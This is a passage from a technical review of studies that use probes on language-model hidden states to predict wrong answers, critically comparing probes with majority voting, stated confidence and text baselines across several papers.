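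Xi and colleagues found that majority voting was almost as accurate as picking the trace with the highest probe score. With 32 traces per question, Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA was 77.8% with the probe and 77.1% with majority voting, compared with 72.9% for a single trace. At least one of the 32 traces was right for 87.9% of the questions, so both methods missed many right answers that the model had produced.

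### How a good detector can be a poor selector

A score can reach a high overall AUROC just by separating easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a model writes ten traces for each of ten questions. Eight traces are right for each of the six easy questions, and one is right for each of the four hard ones. A score gives 0.8 to every trace for an easy question and 0.1 to every trace for a hard one.

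There are 52 right traces and 48 wrong ones, which makes 2,496 pairs.

| Right trace comes from | Wrong trace comes from | Pairs | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 1,728 | Right trace scores higher | 1,728 |
| Easy question | Easy question | 576 | Tie | 288 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 144 | Tie | 72 |
| Hard question | Easy question | 48 | Wrong trace scores higher | 0 |

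The AUROC is 2,088 / 2,496, or 0.84, and the calibration is perfect. But all ten traces for a question have the same score, so choosing by score is a random pick, which is right 52% of the time. Majority voting gets all six easy questions right, for an accuracy of 60%. It gets a hard question wrong whenever some wrong answer appears more than once. A perfect selector would get 100%, because every question has at least one right trace.

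Within-question AUROC suits selection because it compares only traces for the same question. Xi and colleagues computed it on questions where the ten samples included both right and wrong answers. With the four datasets pooled, the probe scored 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. Answer frequency among the samples scored 0.637 and 0.669, and verbalized confidence scored 0.596 and 0.544.

The first two numeric columns of the table show the probe's AUROC, first over all traces and then within questions. The third shows the within-question AUROC of answer frequency, and the last two show accuracy with 32 traces.

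| Model and questions | Probe, all traces | Probe, within question | Frequency, within question | Probe's pick | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 | 77.8% | 77.1% |
| Qwen, EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 31.5% | 30.6% |
| Qwen, NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 | 45.8% | 49.2% |
| Qwen, SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 | 7.4% | 7.7% |
| Ministral, TriviaQA | 0.919 | 0.723 | 0.773 | 71.7% | 72.8% |
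| Ministral, EntityQuestions | 0.902 | 0.672 | 0.704 | 23.1% | 23.7% |
| Ministral, NQ-open | 0.816 | 0.587 | 0.630 | 40.6% | 40.5% |
| Ministral, SimpleQA | 0.628 | 0.555 | 0.533 | 7.2% | 7.8% |

The probe's within-question AUROC is 0.07 to 0.24 below its overall AUROC in every row.

Yuan and colleagues tested the same thing on maths, and their figures are similar. They wrote five traces for each of 50 problems and compared the probe's scores for right and wrong traces of the same problem. They report Cohen's $d$, the gap between the two average scores divided by their standard deviation. If the scores roughly follow normal distributions with equal spread, this converts to an AUROC:

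$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Their $d$ was 0.55 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.63 for the 7B model, 0.13 for the 14B model and 0.69 for Llama 3.1 8B. These correspond to AUROCs of about 0.65, 0.67, 0.54 and 0.69. An AUROC of 0.953 would need a $d$ of about 2.4.

Each of those comparisons covers only 13 to 24 problems, because the traces for most problems were either all correct or all wrong. For the DeepSeek-R1 model, the probe scored correct traces as slightly more likely to be wrong ($d$ = -0.30), but with 14 problems that difference is well within noise. Yuan and colleagues report a range of 0.55 to 0.83 for $d$ in their text, which doesn't match their table.

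The training data may explain much of this. Yuan and colleagues trained on one trace per problem, and Xi and colleagues on about one per question. A probe trained on such data can get most of its training labels right by detecting which questions are hard for the model, and its training data never includes both a right and a wrong trace for the same question. Training on several traces per question might produce a probe that is better at choosing among them.

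Yuan and colleagues' results by step also fit this explanation. In the 3B model, the gap between the probe's average scores for right and wrong traces was largest at the first step, at 0.41. A probe that recognizes hard problems would show this early gap, though they interpret it as the model committing early to a flawed solution. In the 7B model, the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the trace, which looks more like errors building up as the model writes.

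### When a probe picks better answers

Orgad and colleagues got better results from selection, at least on some tasks. They sampled 30 answers to each question and kept the one whose exact answer token their probe rated most likely to be right. The figures below are accuracies for the base version of Mistral 7B. The first column is for the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token.

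| Questions | Most probable tokens | Random pick | Majority vote | Probe's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63% | 54% | 65% | 62% |
| Math | 25% | 36% | 49% | 60% |
| Winobias | 69% | 58% | 62% | 83% |

They say the probe improves accuracy on every task they examined, but on TriviaQA this model does slightly worse with the probe than without it. This is similar to the near tie Xi and colleagues found on the same dataset. The large gains are on Math and Winobias.

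The probe's gains over majority voting depend on how often the model's most common answer is wrong. On TriviaQA questions that the model usually but not always got right, the probe picked a right answer 91% of the time and majority voting 100%. On questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but sometimes the right one, the probe was right 27% of the time and majority voting never. Across these two groups, the probe gets fewer questions right than majority voting if the first group is more than three times as large as the second. On Winobias the probe does much better against majority voting, losing 4 points on the first group and gaining 70 on the second.

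For example, they asked Mistral 7B Instruct which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. It answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the right answer, once, and the probe picked "Blaenavon". They chose this example because the probe succeeded, but on TriviaQA it usually fails on such questions.

On Math, some of the gain may come from avoiding responses that contain no answer. On questions where at least half of the samples contained no answer, majority voting was never right, while the probe's pick was right 22% of the time. Orgad and colleagues also present selecting responses with the probe as a way to study what the model encodes, not as a method for reducing errors.

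Other researchers disagree about how much a model's hidden states can add. According to Xi and colleagues, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inside-Out* that models hold more factual knowledge internally than their outputs show. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) found in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* that hidden states only weakly distinguish the correct response among a model's own samples. Both could be right. In Xi and colleagues' data, the probe's within-question AUROC is higher than that of verbalized confidence but only about 0.65, so the hidden states may contain extra information without reliably identifying the right answer.

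Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, found that a probe helps to choose among several traces. Yuan and colleagues also tested selection, but their probe did little better than a random pick. Although they say their work differs because they studied whether the signal can improve the reasoning itself, the two studies conflict on selection. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues trained their probes to judge the intermediate answers within a trace, while Yuan and colleagues' probe scored only the end of it.

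### Using the probe to repair a trace

Yuan and colleagues also tried to use the probe's signal to correct mistakes. In one test they used steering. If $\hat{w}$ is the direction in which the probe's score for an error increases, they removed a multiple $\alpha$ of that component from the hidden state:

$$h' = h - \alpha \, (h \cdot \hat{w}) \, \hat{w}$$

This raised accuracy by at most 3 points for the 3B model and 4 points for the 7B model. The strongest setting lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 53% to 47%.

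In another test, the model was asked to review its solution and correct any errors. Asking every time lowered accuracy by 3 points. Using a perfect detector to request revisions only for wrong solutions raised it by just 1 point, so a more accurate probe wouldn't have helped much unless the model also got better at fixing its errors.

They also copied hidden states from a correct trace into an incorrect one for the same problem. An equal blend of the two reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero. They conclude that the error signal indicates mistakes but doesn't cause them. The blending test is weak evidence for this, because mixing hidden states from two different texts disrupts the rest of the model's computation as well as the error signal. When they subtracted only the error direction, the 3B model's accuracy hardly changed, and the 7B model's rose from 33% to 47%. The 7B accuracies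 are all multiples of one fifteenth, so the test probably used about 15 problems, in which case the model solved only two more than before.

### Finding the step where a trace fails

A probe that could locate the failing step would let a system go back to that point and continue from there, instead of starting again. Subhnil and colleagues defined the failing step by what happens when the model continues from each point. They split each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens. From about every second step, they let the model write 8 or 16 fresh continuations and counted how many reached the right answer. Write $V_t$ for the chance of success from step $t$. The failing step is the first one after which the chance never again rises above 10% in that trace:

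$$V^*_t = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}, \qquad t_{\text{fail}} = \min\{t : V^*_t \le 0.1\}$$

The table sorts wrong traces into three types. The last two columns give the share that a correctness probe missed, meaning it rated the finished trace at least 50% likely to be right.

| Type of failure | What the continuations show | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Almost no continuation succeeds, even from the start | 72% | 80% |
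| Failing step | Success is possible until one step, then almost never | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | Success remains possible throughout | 49% | 47% |

The probe is best at catching near misses, which are the failures that a fresh attempt is most likely to fix. However, this depends on what the probe is trained to predict. For the 8B model, the correctness probe scored a trace with a failing step above a near miss 76% of the time. A probe trained on the same hidden states to predict the success rates of continuations did so only 40% of the time.

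The baseline for the probes in locating the failing step is a rule that uses only the length of the trace. Failing steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model, so the rule always guesses the same fraction of the way through. A guess counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the failing one.

On 2,289 traces from the 4B model, a probe trained to predict the failing step had a hit rate of 46.3%, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. For the 8B model, the only probe tested was one that predicts the chance of success at each step. Its hit rate was 42.9% or 40.5%, depending on its inputs, compared with 50.3% for the rule. An average of five of the 4B probes beat the rule by 2.6 points, but only under one of the two training schemes tested. A hit only narrows the search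 to five steps, or at least 2,000 tokens.

Label noise may hide some of what the probes can do. Subhnil and colleagues compared their labels with ones based on more continuations and found 64% agreement with 8 continuations per step and 75% with 16. For about half of the traces, the hidden state they stored for the final step came from an earlier step, and they didn't rerun the tests with the right positions. They think label noise matters more than this error, since the averaged probes contained some information beyond trace length.

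Sampling continuations can locate the failing step without a probe, but it takes much more computation. In a replay on stored data from the 4B model, a search that tested an average of 6.6 points per trace came within two steps of the failing step 80% of the time. With at least four continuations per point, the search needs an average of at least 26 partial solutions per trace. The 80% is probably too high, because the search used the same continuations that had defined the failing steps.

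## How much of a probe's lead comes from the test set

A probe can learn anything in its training data that correlates with the labels. If the wrong answers in a dataset are worded differently from the right ones, a probe can score well by picking up the wording. Test questions from the same dataset won't reveal this, because their answers differ in the same way. Stated confidence and agreement across samples aren't fitted to the dataset, so they don't have this advantage. Some of a probe's lead over them may therefore come from the test set.

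### Test sets with the answers written in

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compares 22 methods for detecting false or unsupported text on six datasets. The paper tests all 22 on Llama 3.3 70B and a few on eleven other open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains a correct answer and a false one, prepared in advance, so the model only reads them. In the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, a model wrote each response freely, and human experts or an automated judge labelled it afterwards.

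To measure how much the wording of an answer reveals about whether it is correct, they added a baseline that has no access to any language model. It compares the words of the false answer with those of the reference answer and gives rare words more weight. The table shows AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B. The first four datasets have the answers in the prompt.

| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
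|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity, no model | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | n/a | 0.77 |
| Linear probe on one layer | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Linear probe on differences between layers | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Average difference between right and false answers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.44 | n/a | n/a |
| Spread of hidden states over ten samples | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
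| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Agreement over ten samples | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The one-layer probe is a linear version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, and the layer-difference probe is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own.

On HaluEval, word overlap alone scores 0.98, so a high score on that test isn't evidence that a method uses the model's internal state. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu repeated the test with freely written responses, the layer-difference probe's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

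The text baseline is much weaker on the other three datasets with prepared answers, and it doesn't explain every inflated score. On MedHallu, scoring answers by the average difference between right and false ones reaches 1.00, while the text baseline gets 0.71. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the perfect score to GPT-4 having written the MedHallu pairs with access to the reference answer. The baseline also needs the reference answer, so nobody could use it as a detector. As printed, its formula gives one number for each pair of answers, and it is unclear how that number ranks the two.

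Some of the paper's numbers conflict, so the general finding about leaked answers is more reliable than any single figure. For example, the layer-difference probe scores 0.55 on MedHallu in the main results but 0.89 in a later check of the high scores.

### What survived the controls

Hussain and Kantarcioglu required any AUROC above 0.85 to have a 95% interval entirely above 0.80 and to beat the text baseline by more than 0.05. Three results passed, all on HaluBench: the layer-difference probe (0.915), a combination of four methods (0.956), and a probe on how the hidden state changes across the answer (0.966). The last is hard to interpret because they say elsewhere that the method works only when the prompt contains the answers. The check didn't include the one-layer probe, but its AUROC of 0.911 gives it almost the same lead as the layer-difference probe.

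That lead is about 0.14. The paper's calculation uses the text baseline of 0.77 from the results table for HaluBench, so wording predicts a good deal even on the dataset where probes did best. A diagram in the paper, however, shows the baseline near 0.50 on freely written responses, which would make the lead about 0.41.

On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the probe loses most of its lead. The one-layer probe averaged 0.706 over the twelve models, compared with 0.69 for the text baseline. It beat the baseline on seven models, but by more than 0.05 on only two. Its score on Qwen2.5-72B, 0.874, was far higher than on any other model.

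Neither probe worked on RAGTruth, where the responses summarize source passages or answer questions from them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that all the methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 there, but their table gives 0.78 for the spread of hidden states over ten samples. This method combines a probe with sampling by fitting a linear probe to how much each number in the hidden state varies between sampled responses. It also scored 0.82 on HaluBench. On TruthfulQA it scored 0.27, well below chance, because the hidden states vary little on popular myths. Sampling consistency fails in a similar way when a model repeats the same mistake across samples.

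The RAGTruth and HaluBench results may also be weak evidence of how well probes predict a model's own mistakes. In each dataset, the numbers of right and wrong responses are the same for all twelve models, so the probes were probably detecting errors in a shared set of responses written by other systems.

### A single shift in the average hidden state

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, examined what a probe picks up when a model reads prepared answers. They used base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, with right and false answers from TruthfulQA, the dialogues in HaluEval, and FaithDial, a set of conversations. They took the hidden state at the last token and computed the difference between the average for false answers and the average for right ones:

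$$\delta = \mu_{\text{false}} - \mu_{\text{right}}$$

They then tested how well a classifier performed using different parts of the hidden state. The figures are averages over the nine model-dataset pairs.

| What the classifier could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Only the direction δ | 0.834 |
| δ and four other directions | 0.891 |
| The whole hidden state, no regularization | 0.928 |
| The whole hidden state, strong regularization | 0.952 |
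| Everything except δ | 0.499 |

One direction out of roughly 4,000 gives about three quarters of the full probe's advantage over chance. It accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the hidden states, so the answers differ mostly in ways unrelated to the label.

The fall to 0.499 doesn't show that the probe used only δ. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The second is random noise $n$, and the first is $n$ for a right answer and $n + 1$ for a false one. The averages for right and false answers differ only in the first number, so δ points along it. Scoring by the first number alone works imperfectly because the noise hides the shift, but a probe that subtracts the second number from the first gets exactly 0 for every right answer and 1 for every false one. If a researcher removes the first number, the AUROC still falls to 0.5, because only noise remains.

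The same thing happens with 4,000 numbers. Once δ is removed, the two groups have the same average in every remaining direction, so a linear classifier can barely tell them apart. The accuracy of any linear probe is therefore almost certain to fall to chance, whatever the shift represents.

The example also shows that a full probe can beat δ by using the other numbers to cancel noise, even when all the evidence comes from a shift in the averages. Lee and colleagues tested this with a classifier that corrects δ for correlations between the numbers in the hidden state. It scored 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952. A nonlinear network with 256 units came within 0.002 of the linear probe in all nine pairings. None of the more complicated classifiers they designed did better, so a well-regularized linear probe is enough on this kind of data.

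It is harder to establish what the shift represents, because anything that differs on average between the two groups of answers can produce one, including truth, tone or a writer's habits when inventing false answers. Lee and colleagues found that δ points in very different directions on different datasets. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between δ from different datasets averaged 0.12, compared with 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA that contained different categories of question. Random directions would give about 0.01.

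Lee and colleagues take this to mean that different kinds of false answer shift the hidden state in different ways. Another possible explanation is that each dataset has its own quirks of writing and formatting. The comparison within TruthfulQA doesn't separate the two, because both halves share the same quirks and we would expect a high cosine either way.

Their other evidence is mixed. Answer length alone gave an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61, so length doesn't explain the probe's results, but wording still could, and wording was the problem with HaluEval's question-answering set. They also found that pushing Qwen's hidden states along δ made its TruthfulQA answers less truthful, while removing the δ component made them more truthful. That is better evidence that δ affects the model's answers, though it comes from one model on one dataset.

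The most relevant result for predicting a model's own mistakes comes from a small pilot. Lee and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer the 817 TruthfulQA questions, and 370 of its answers were false. The δ from prepared answers scored 0.477 on the model's answers, about chance, and its cosine with the δ computed from those answers was -0.095. A probe on prepared answers had scored 0.943. So a probe that distinguishes true from false text while the model reads may do no better than chance on text the model writes. Lee and colleagues state this limit and don't claim that their results apply to a model's own output.

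### The objection about labels

Even on a clean dataset, there is an argument that a probe's lead over the other signals is unfair:

1. A probe trains on answers marked right or wrong, while verbalized confidence and sampling consistency normally use no marked answers.
2. With those marks, a probe can learn which topics and kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.
3. A high AUROC may then come from recognizing difficult questions, not from any sign of doubt about the particular answer.
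4. What the probe has learned may hold only on the dataset it was trained on.

To test whether labels alone explain a probe's lead, researchers can fit the other signals to the same labels. They usually do this by recalibration, but that leaves AUROC unchanged and so removes only part of the advantage. Training a classifier on the other signals is a stricter control. In Wang's test on financial questions, a classifier trained on four output scores did little better than the best single one and performed well below the probe on FinQA, so labels explain little of the probe's lead there.

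*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) applies several of these controls to Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained on about 20,000 graded answers from 16 other datasets and kept 2,000 for recalibrating the scores. They tested on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, with and without the answer options. Sampling was well calibrated but ranked answers very poorly. Verbalized confidence ranked them about as well as the weaker trained methods, but was poorly calibrated even after rescaling.

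One of the trained methods was a probe, a small network on the last layer's hidden state. The others used LoRA, which adjusts the model by training a small number of extra weights. The probe beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions. When the questions had no answer options, only the LoRA methods did well.

### Difficulty or doubt

To test whether a probe detects difficult questions, a researcher can train a classifier on the text with the same labels. Kapoor and colleagues did this with sentence embeddings, lists of numbers from a separate model that summarize a text's meaning. The embedding classifiers did about as well as the probe on questions without answer options, so using the language model's hidden states gave the probe no measurable advantage there.

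Probes do better in later studies with weaker text baselines. In the Qwen2.5 audit and Yuan and colleagues' maths test, the best probes beat classifiers based on word counts.

Kapoor and colleagues also replaced the model's answers with incorrect options but kept the labels recording whether the model had been right, so only the question could predict the label. A model fine-tuned on this data did about as well as the frozen probe, so knowing which questions are hard is enough to match the probe. A model fine-tuned on the real answers did much better, because it could also judge whether the answer fits the question.

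In another test, Mistral 7B was better than Llama 2 7B at predicting which of Llama's answers were right. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that this kind of confidence estimate probably doesn't depend on information that only the model has about itself. But Mistral may have learned more of the answers, which could outweigh any private information Llama has about its own uncertainty.

Their probe was also weak by later standards because it read the last layer, where probes usually do worse than in the middle layers. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, a linear probe scored 0.918 on the last layer and 0.952 on the best. A middle-layer probe on the answer token might have beaten the embedding classifiers, so the 2024 result doesn't show a limit on all probes.

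Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty. In the earlier reasoning results, much of the probes' lead disappeared under this control, but most of the probes stayed above chance, so they hold some information about the particular answer.

A system that only has to withhold doubtful answers can rely on a question's difficulty just as well as on the model's doubt. But if a text classifier predicts difficulty as well as the probe does, the system doesn't need the hidden states, and the same method would work on a closed model. The controls matter most for the claim that a model's internals hold knowledge of its own errors that its answers don't show.

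### Moving a probe to a new dataset

In 2024, Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the others. They counted an AUROC of 0.4 as 0.6, to allow for probes that had learned a signal in reverse, so no score could fall below 0.5. Most scores for Mistral 7B Instruct were above 0.5, but under that rule this is very little evidence that wrong answers have something in common across tasks.

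They then subtracted the score of a baseline that needs no training, the lowest logit in the exact answer. The transferred probes rarely beat it. The exceptions were mostly among tasks that need similar skills, such as the three that test recall of facts (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and film casts) or the three that test common sense. They conclude that models have several separate signals of correctness, each tied to a skill. They couldn't explain why probes trained on TriviaQA transferred to maths but not the other way round.

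Kapoor and colleagues found a similar limit when only the question format changed. A probe trained on multiple-choice questions did not transfer well to the same kind of question without options. A fine-tuned model transferred better and even beat a probe trained directly on questions without options.

They also tried their fine-tuned models on 62 easy programming problems, a task absent from the training data. For Mistral 7B, the AUROC was 0.851, compared with 0.662 when the same model was simply asked whether its answer was right. Llama 2 7B appeared to gain even more, from 0.569 to 0.800, but it solved only two of the 62 problems (3.2%), so its AUROC depends almost entirely on where those two solutions ranked.

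The 2026 results are worse where the datasets differ more. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained their layer-difference probe on each of the six datasets and tested it on the other five. The 30 transfer scores average 0.50, and only two are above 0.6. The best is 0.725, for a probe trained on HaluEval and tested on HaluBench. They say that probes transfer well between datasets of the same type, but HaluEval has prepared answers and HaluBench has freely written ones. Their datasets also use different definitions of an error. In RAGTruth a response is wrong if the source passages don't support it, while in TruthfulQA an answer is wrong if it is false.

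Lee and colleagues also trained the probe on 500 examples from the new dataset before testing it there. Across six transfers with Mistral 7B, the AUROC ranged from 0.641 to 0.746 and averaged 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Lee and colleagues call this a rapid recovery. But the examples from the old dataset may have hurt the probe. One trained on only the 500 new examples might have scored higher, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes came close to their best TruthfulQA scores with 250 labelled examples.

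Probes transfer much better between similar question sets. Xi and colleagues' TriviaQA probe still ranked the model's own answers well on two of three other sets of short factual questions, which fits Orgad and colleagues' finding about skills. The label may also matter, because Kossen and colleagues' disagreement probes transferred better than correctness probes. A probe can rank answers well on a new task and still give the wrong probabilities, as Xi and colleagues' probe did on maths.

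## Why stated confidence departs from the internal signal

A model computes its stated confidence from its own hidden states, yet a probe on those hidden states often predicts mistakes better than the stated number does. Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- Some small models give a stock number, such as 90, whatever the question.
- The stated number depends on one direction in the hidden states, and the model's accuracy shows up along another.
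- The model evaluates its answer just after writing it, but its stated confidence carries only part of that evaluation.
- The number reflects whether the model will stand by its answer, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is right.

In some experiments there was little to explain, because the hidden states predicted correctness no better than the model's outputs did.

### Right 70% of the time at 93%

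Stated confidence can differ from the internal signal only in scale. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast news events. Given a question and several news articles, the model writes a reasoning trace, an answer and a probability. Some of the researchers work for Eternis, which made the forecaster.

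One study trained probes to predict whether a forecast would prove right, and compared the best-calibrated kind with the stated probability on 3,020 forecasts. Both had an AUROC of about 0.76, but the probe's expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probability. Stated probabilities below 0.5 were nearly calibrated, but forecasts stated at 0.75 came true only 44% of the time, and those stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time.

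The stated confidence ranked the forecasts as well as the probe did, but its values were too high. Replacing 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44 would close much of the gap without access to hidden states. In Ghosh and colleagues' audit, the three signals also had similar calibration errors after rescaling.

Rescaling the stated probability cannot improve how it ranks answers, however, and its AUROC fell to 0.587 on questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage. The probe's calibration also got worse on these questions, but its ECE of 0.140 was still lower than the stated probability's 0.178.

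The low calibration error also depended on the kind of probe. Attention probes ranked the forecasts about as well as the probe the researchers chose, which measures how features vary together across the trace, but they were persistently overconfident. Fitting the probe produces the calibrated probability, which isn't already present in the hidden states, and some probe designs are better calibrated than others.

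The gap between stated probabilities and probes was larger for two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. Their stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.287 and 0.255, respectively, compared with 0.054 and 0.102 for the probes. The probes also ranked forecasts better, by about 0.1 AUROC. Some traces already contained the answer or a probability, which the probe could pick up. Without those traces, the probes' AUROC lead was still clear for GLM-4.5-Air (0.110) but uncertain for GLM-4.7-Flash (0.055, with an interval that includes zero).

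The researchers also varied the sampling temperature of the 8B forecaster. As the temperature rose to about 1.6, the share of samples that gave the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while the average stated probability stayed near 50% and accuracy stayed near 37%. The researchers present the steady stated probability as a sign of the calibration problem, but a well-calibrated forecaster wouldn't have lowered its average either, because accuracy didn't fall. The problem is the constant gap of 13 points between stated probability and accuracy.

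### Numbers that hardly move

A model that states nearly the same confidence every time has a worse problem than a stretched scale. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested two models of about 2 billion parameters that answer questions about images. The models had to identify the food in each of 100 photographs from four options. Ferdous then degraded the photographs in six ways, such as blur, glare and low light, at three levels of severity.

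Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. On the darkest photographs it was 0.87, while accuracy was 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The other model, SmolVLM, gave a usable confidence number in only one of five pilot attempts. Ferdous compares stated confidence with the average probability of the answer's tokens. Ferdous calls this average "internal confidence", though it comes from the model's output distribution and involves no probe.

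Token probability looks far better on most conditions, but many of the comparisons depend on a handful of mistakes.

| Photographs | Mistakes, out of about 100 | Stated confidence, AUROC | Token probability, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Severe motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

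The result for clean photographs depends on where a single wrong answer ranked among 99 right ones, so severe glare gives better evidence of a gap between the two signals. In severe low light, the only condition with many mistakes, stated confidence did slightly better than the internal signal, but neither predicted mistakes well.

Ferdous suggests that stating a confidence number is a learned habit of wording, and that small models fall back on a stock reply. The small Qwen2.5 models in the audit also gave numbers bunched near the top of the scale. But Ferdous used only one prompt for each model and concedes that the prompt may partly explain the near-constant 0.90. Stated confidence can change a lot with the format of the request, so other prompts might produce more varied numbers.

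### Two directions in the hidden states

Some models' stated confidence varies from question to question without tracking accuracy well, which stock replies can't explain. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause in the hidden states of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used three prompts, which asked the model to solve a problem, to rate its confidence without solving the problem, or to give a rating and then a solution.

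Miao and Ungar sampled 50 answers to each question and fitted a linear probe to predict the share that were correct. They fitted a second probe to predict the model's stated confidence. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained 55% of the variance in accuracy on test questions, and the second explained 85% of the variance in stated confidence. The two probes' weight vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when it states its confidence.

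Right angles between two probes' weights are only limited evidence that the probes measure different things. Suppose a hidden state contains the readings of two thermometers in the same room. A probe that uses only the first thermometer and a probe that uses only the second have a cosine of 0, yet their outputs are nearly identical. Because a single pair of directions could mislead, Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. These sets were about as far apart as random ones, with an average angle of 76° to 80° compared with 79°. But probes that use two such sets could still have outputs that rise and fall together.

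Their other measurement suggests some overlap between how the hidden states represent stated confidence and accuracy. They took the difference between the average hidden states for high and low stated confidence, and did the same for high and low accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

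With the joint prompt, the cosine fell as low as -0.63, so the direction of higher confidence pointed partly towards lower accuracy. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes the effort of solving a problem for a sign that it is doing well. But they say they always used hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. If so, the request to solve the problem caused the reversal, not the effort of solving it.

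They also steered the models along the stated-confidence direction while the models wrote their ratings. Llama's average confidence on MATH problems was 45% without steering, 18% when steered one way and 86% when steered the other. This is good evidence that the direction affects the stated number.

In a final test, the accuracy probe set the steering strength for each question, and the stated confidence was averaged over 50 samples. The ECE on MATH fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The probe had already estimated each question's accuracy, so the steered confidence is mostly the probe's estimate passed through the model. The test shows that a model can state calibrated confidence when an external probe supplies the target.

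Research on wording and on training suggests a similar separation between stated confidence and the internal signal. According to Xi and colleagues, Ji and colleagues (2025) found that the uncertainty a model expresses in its wording lies along one linear direction that is only loosely related to semantic uncertainty. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training a model to state calibrated confidence mainly improves the late step that turns hidden states into a stated number.

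The forecasting study gives some evidence that stated confidence and the internal signal are not fully separate. Sarfati and colleagues removed real articles from the prompt or inserted fabricated ones, and recorded how the stated probability and the probe's score changed. Over 1,792 such changes, the two moved in the same direction 84% of the time, compared with about half the time for signals with unrelated causes. The forecaster's training may have linked the two more closely than in an ordinary model.

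### An evaluation just after the answer

Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind led four of the studies on this question, with different co-authors, so they are more likely to agree with one another than four independent studies would be. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested whether a model works out its confidence only when asked, or does so while answering and stores the result. By blocking and altering the flow of information between tokens, the researchers found that the model gathers information from the answer's tokens, stores it at the first token after the answer, and retrieves it later when it writes its confidence score. The stored state also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

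Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, then tested what else the model uses this evaluation for. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions, always picking the most probable token, and stated its confidence. It got 75.5% right. Next the researchers showed it each question with its own answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and asked for a second answer.

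Stated confidence predicted correctness about as well as the probability of the answer's tokens, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76 respectively. In its yes-or-no verdicts, the model endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. By these figures, it rejected only about 9% of its answers, and about 84% of those were wrong. Its endorsements were much less informative, because 18% of the endorsed answers were wrong, compared with 24.5% of all answers.

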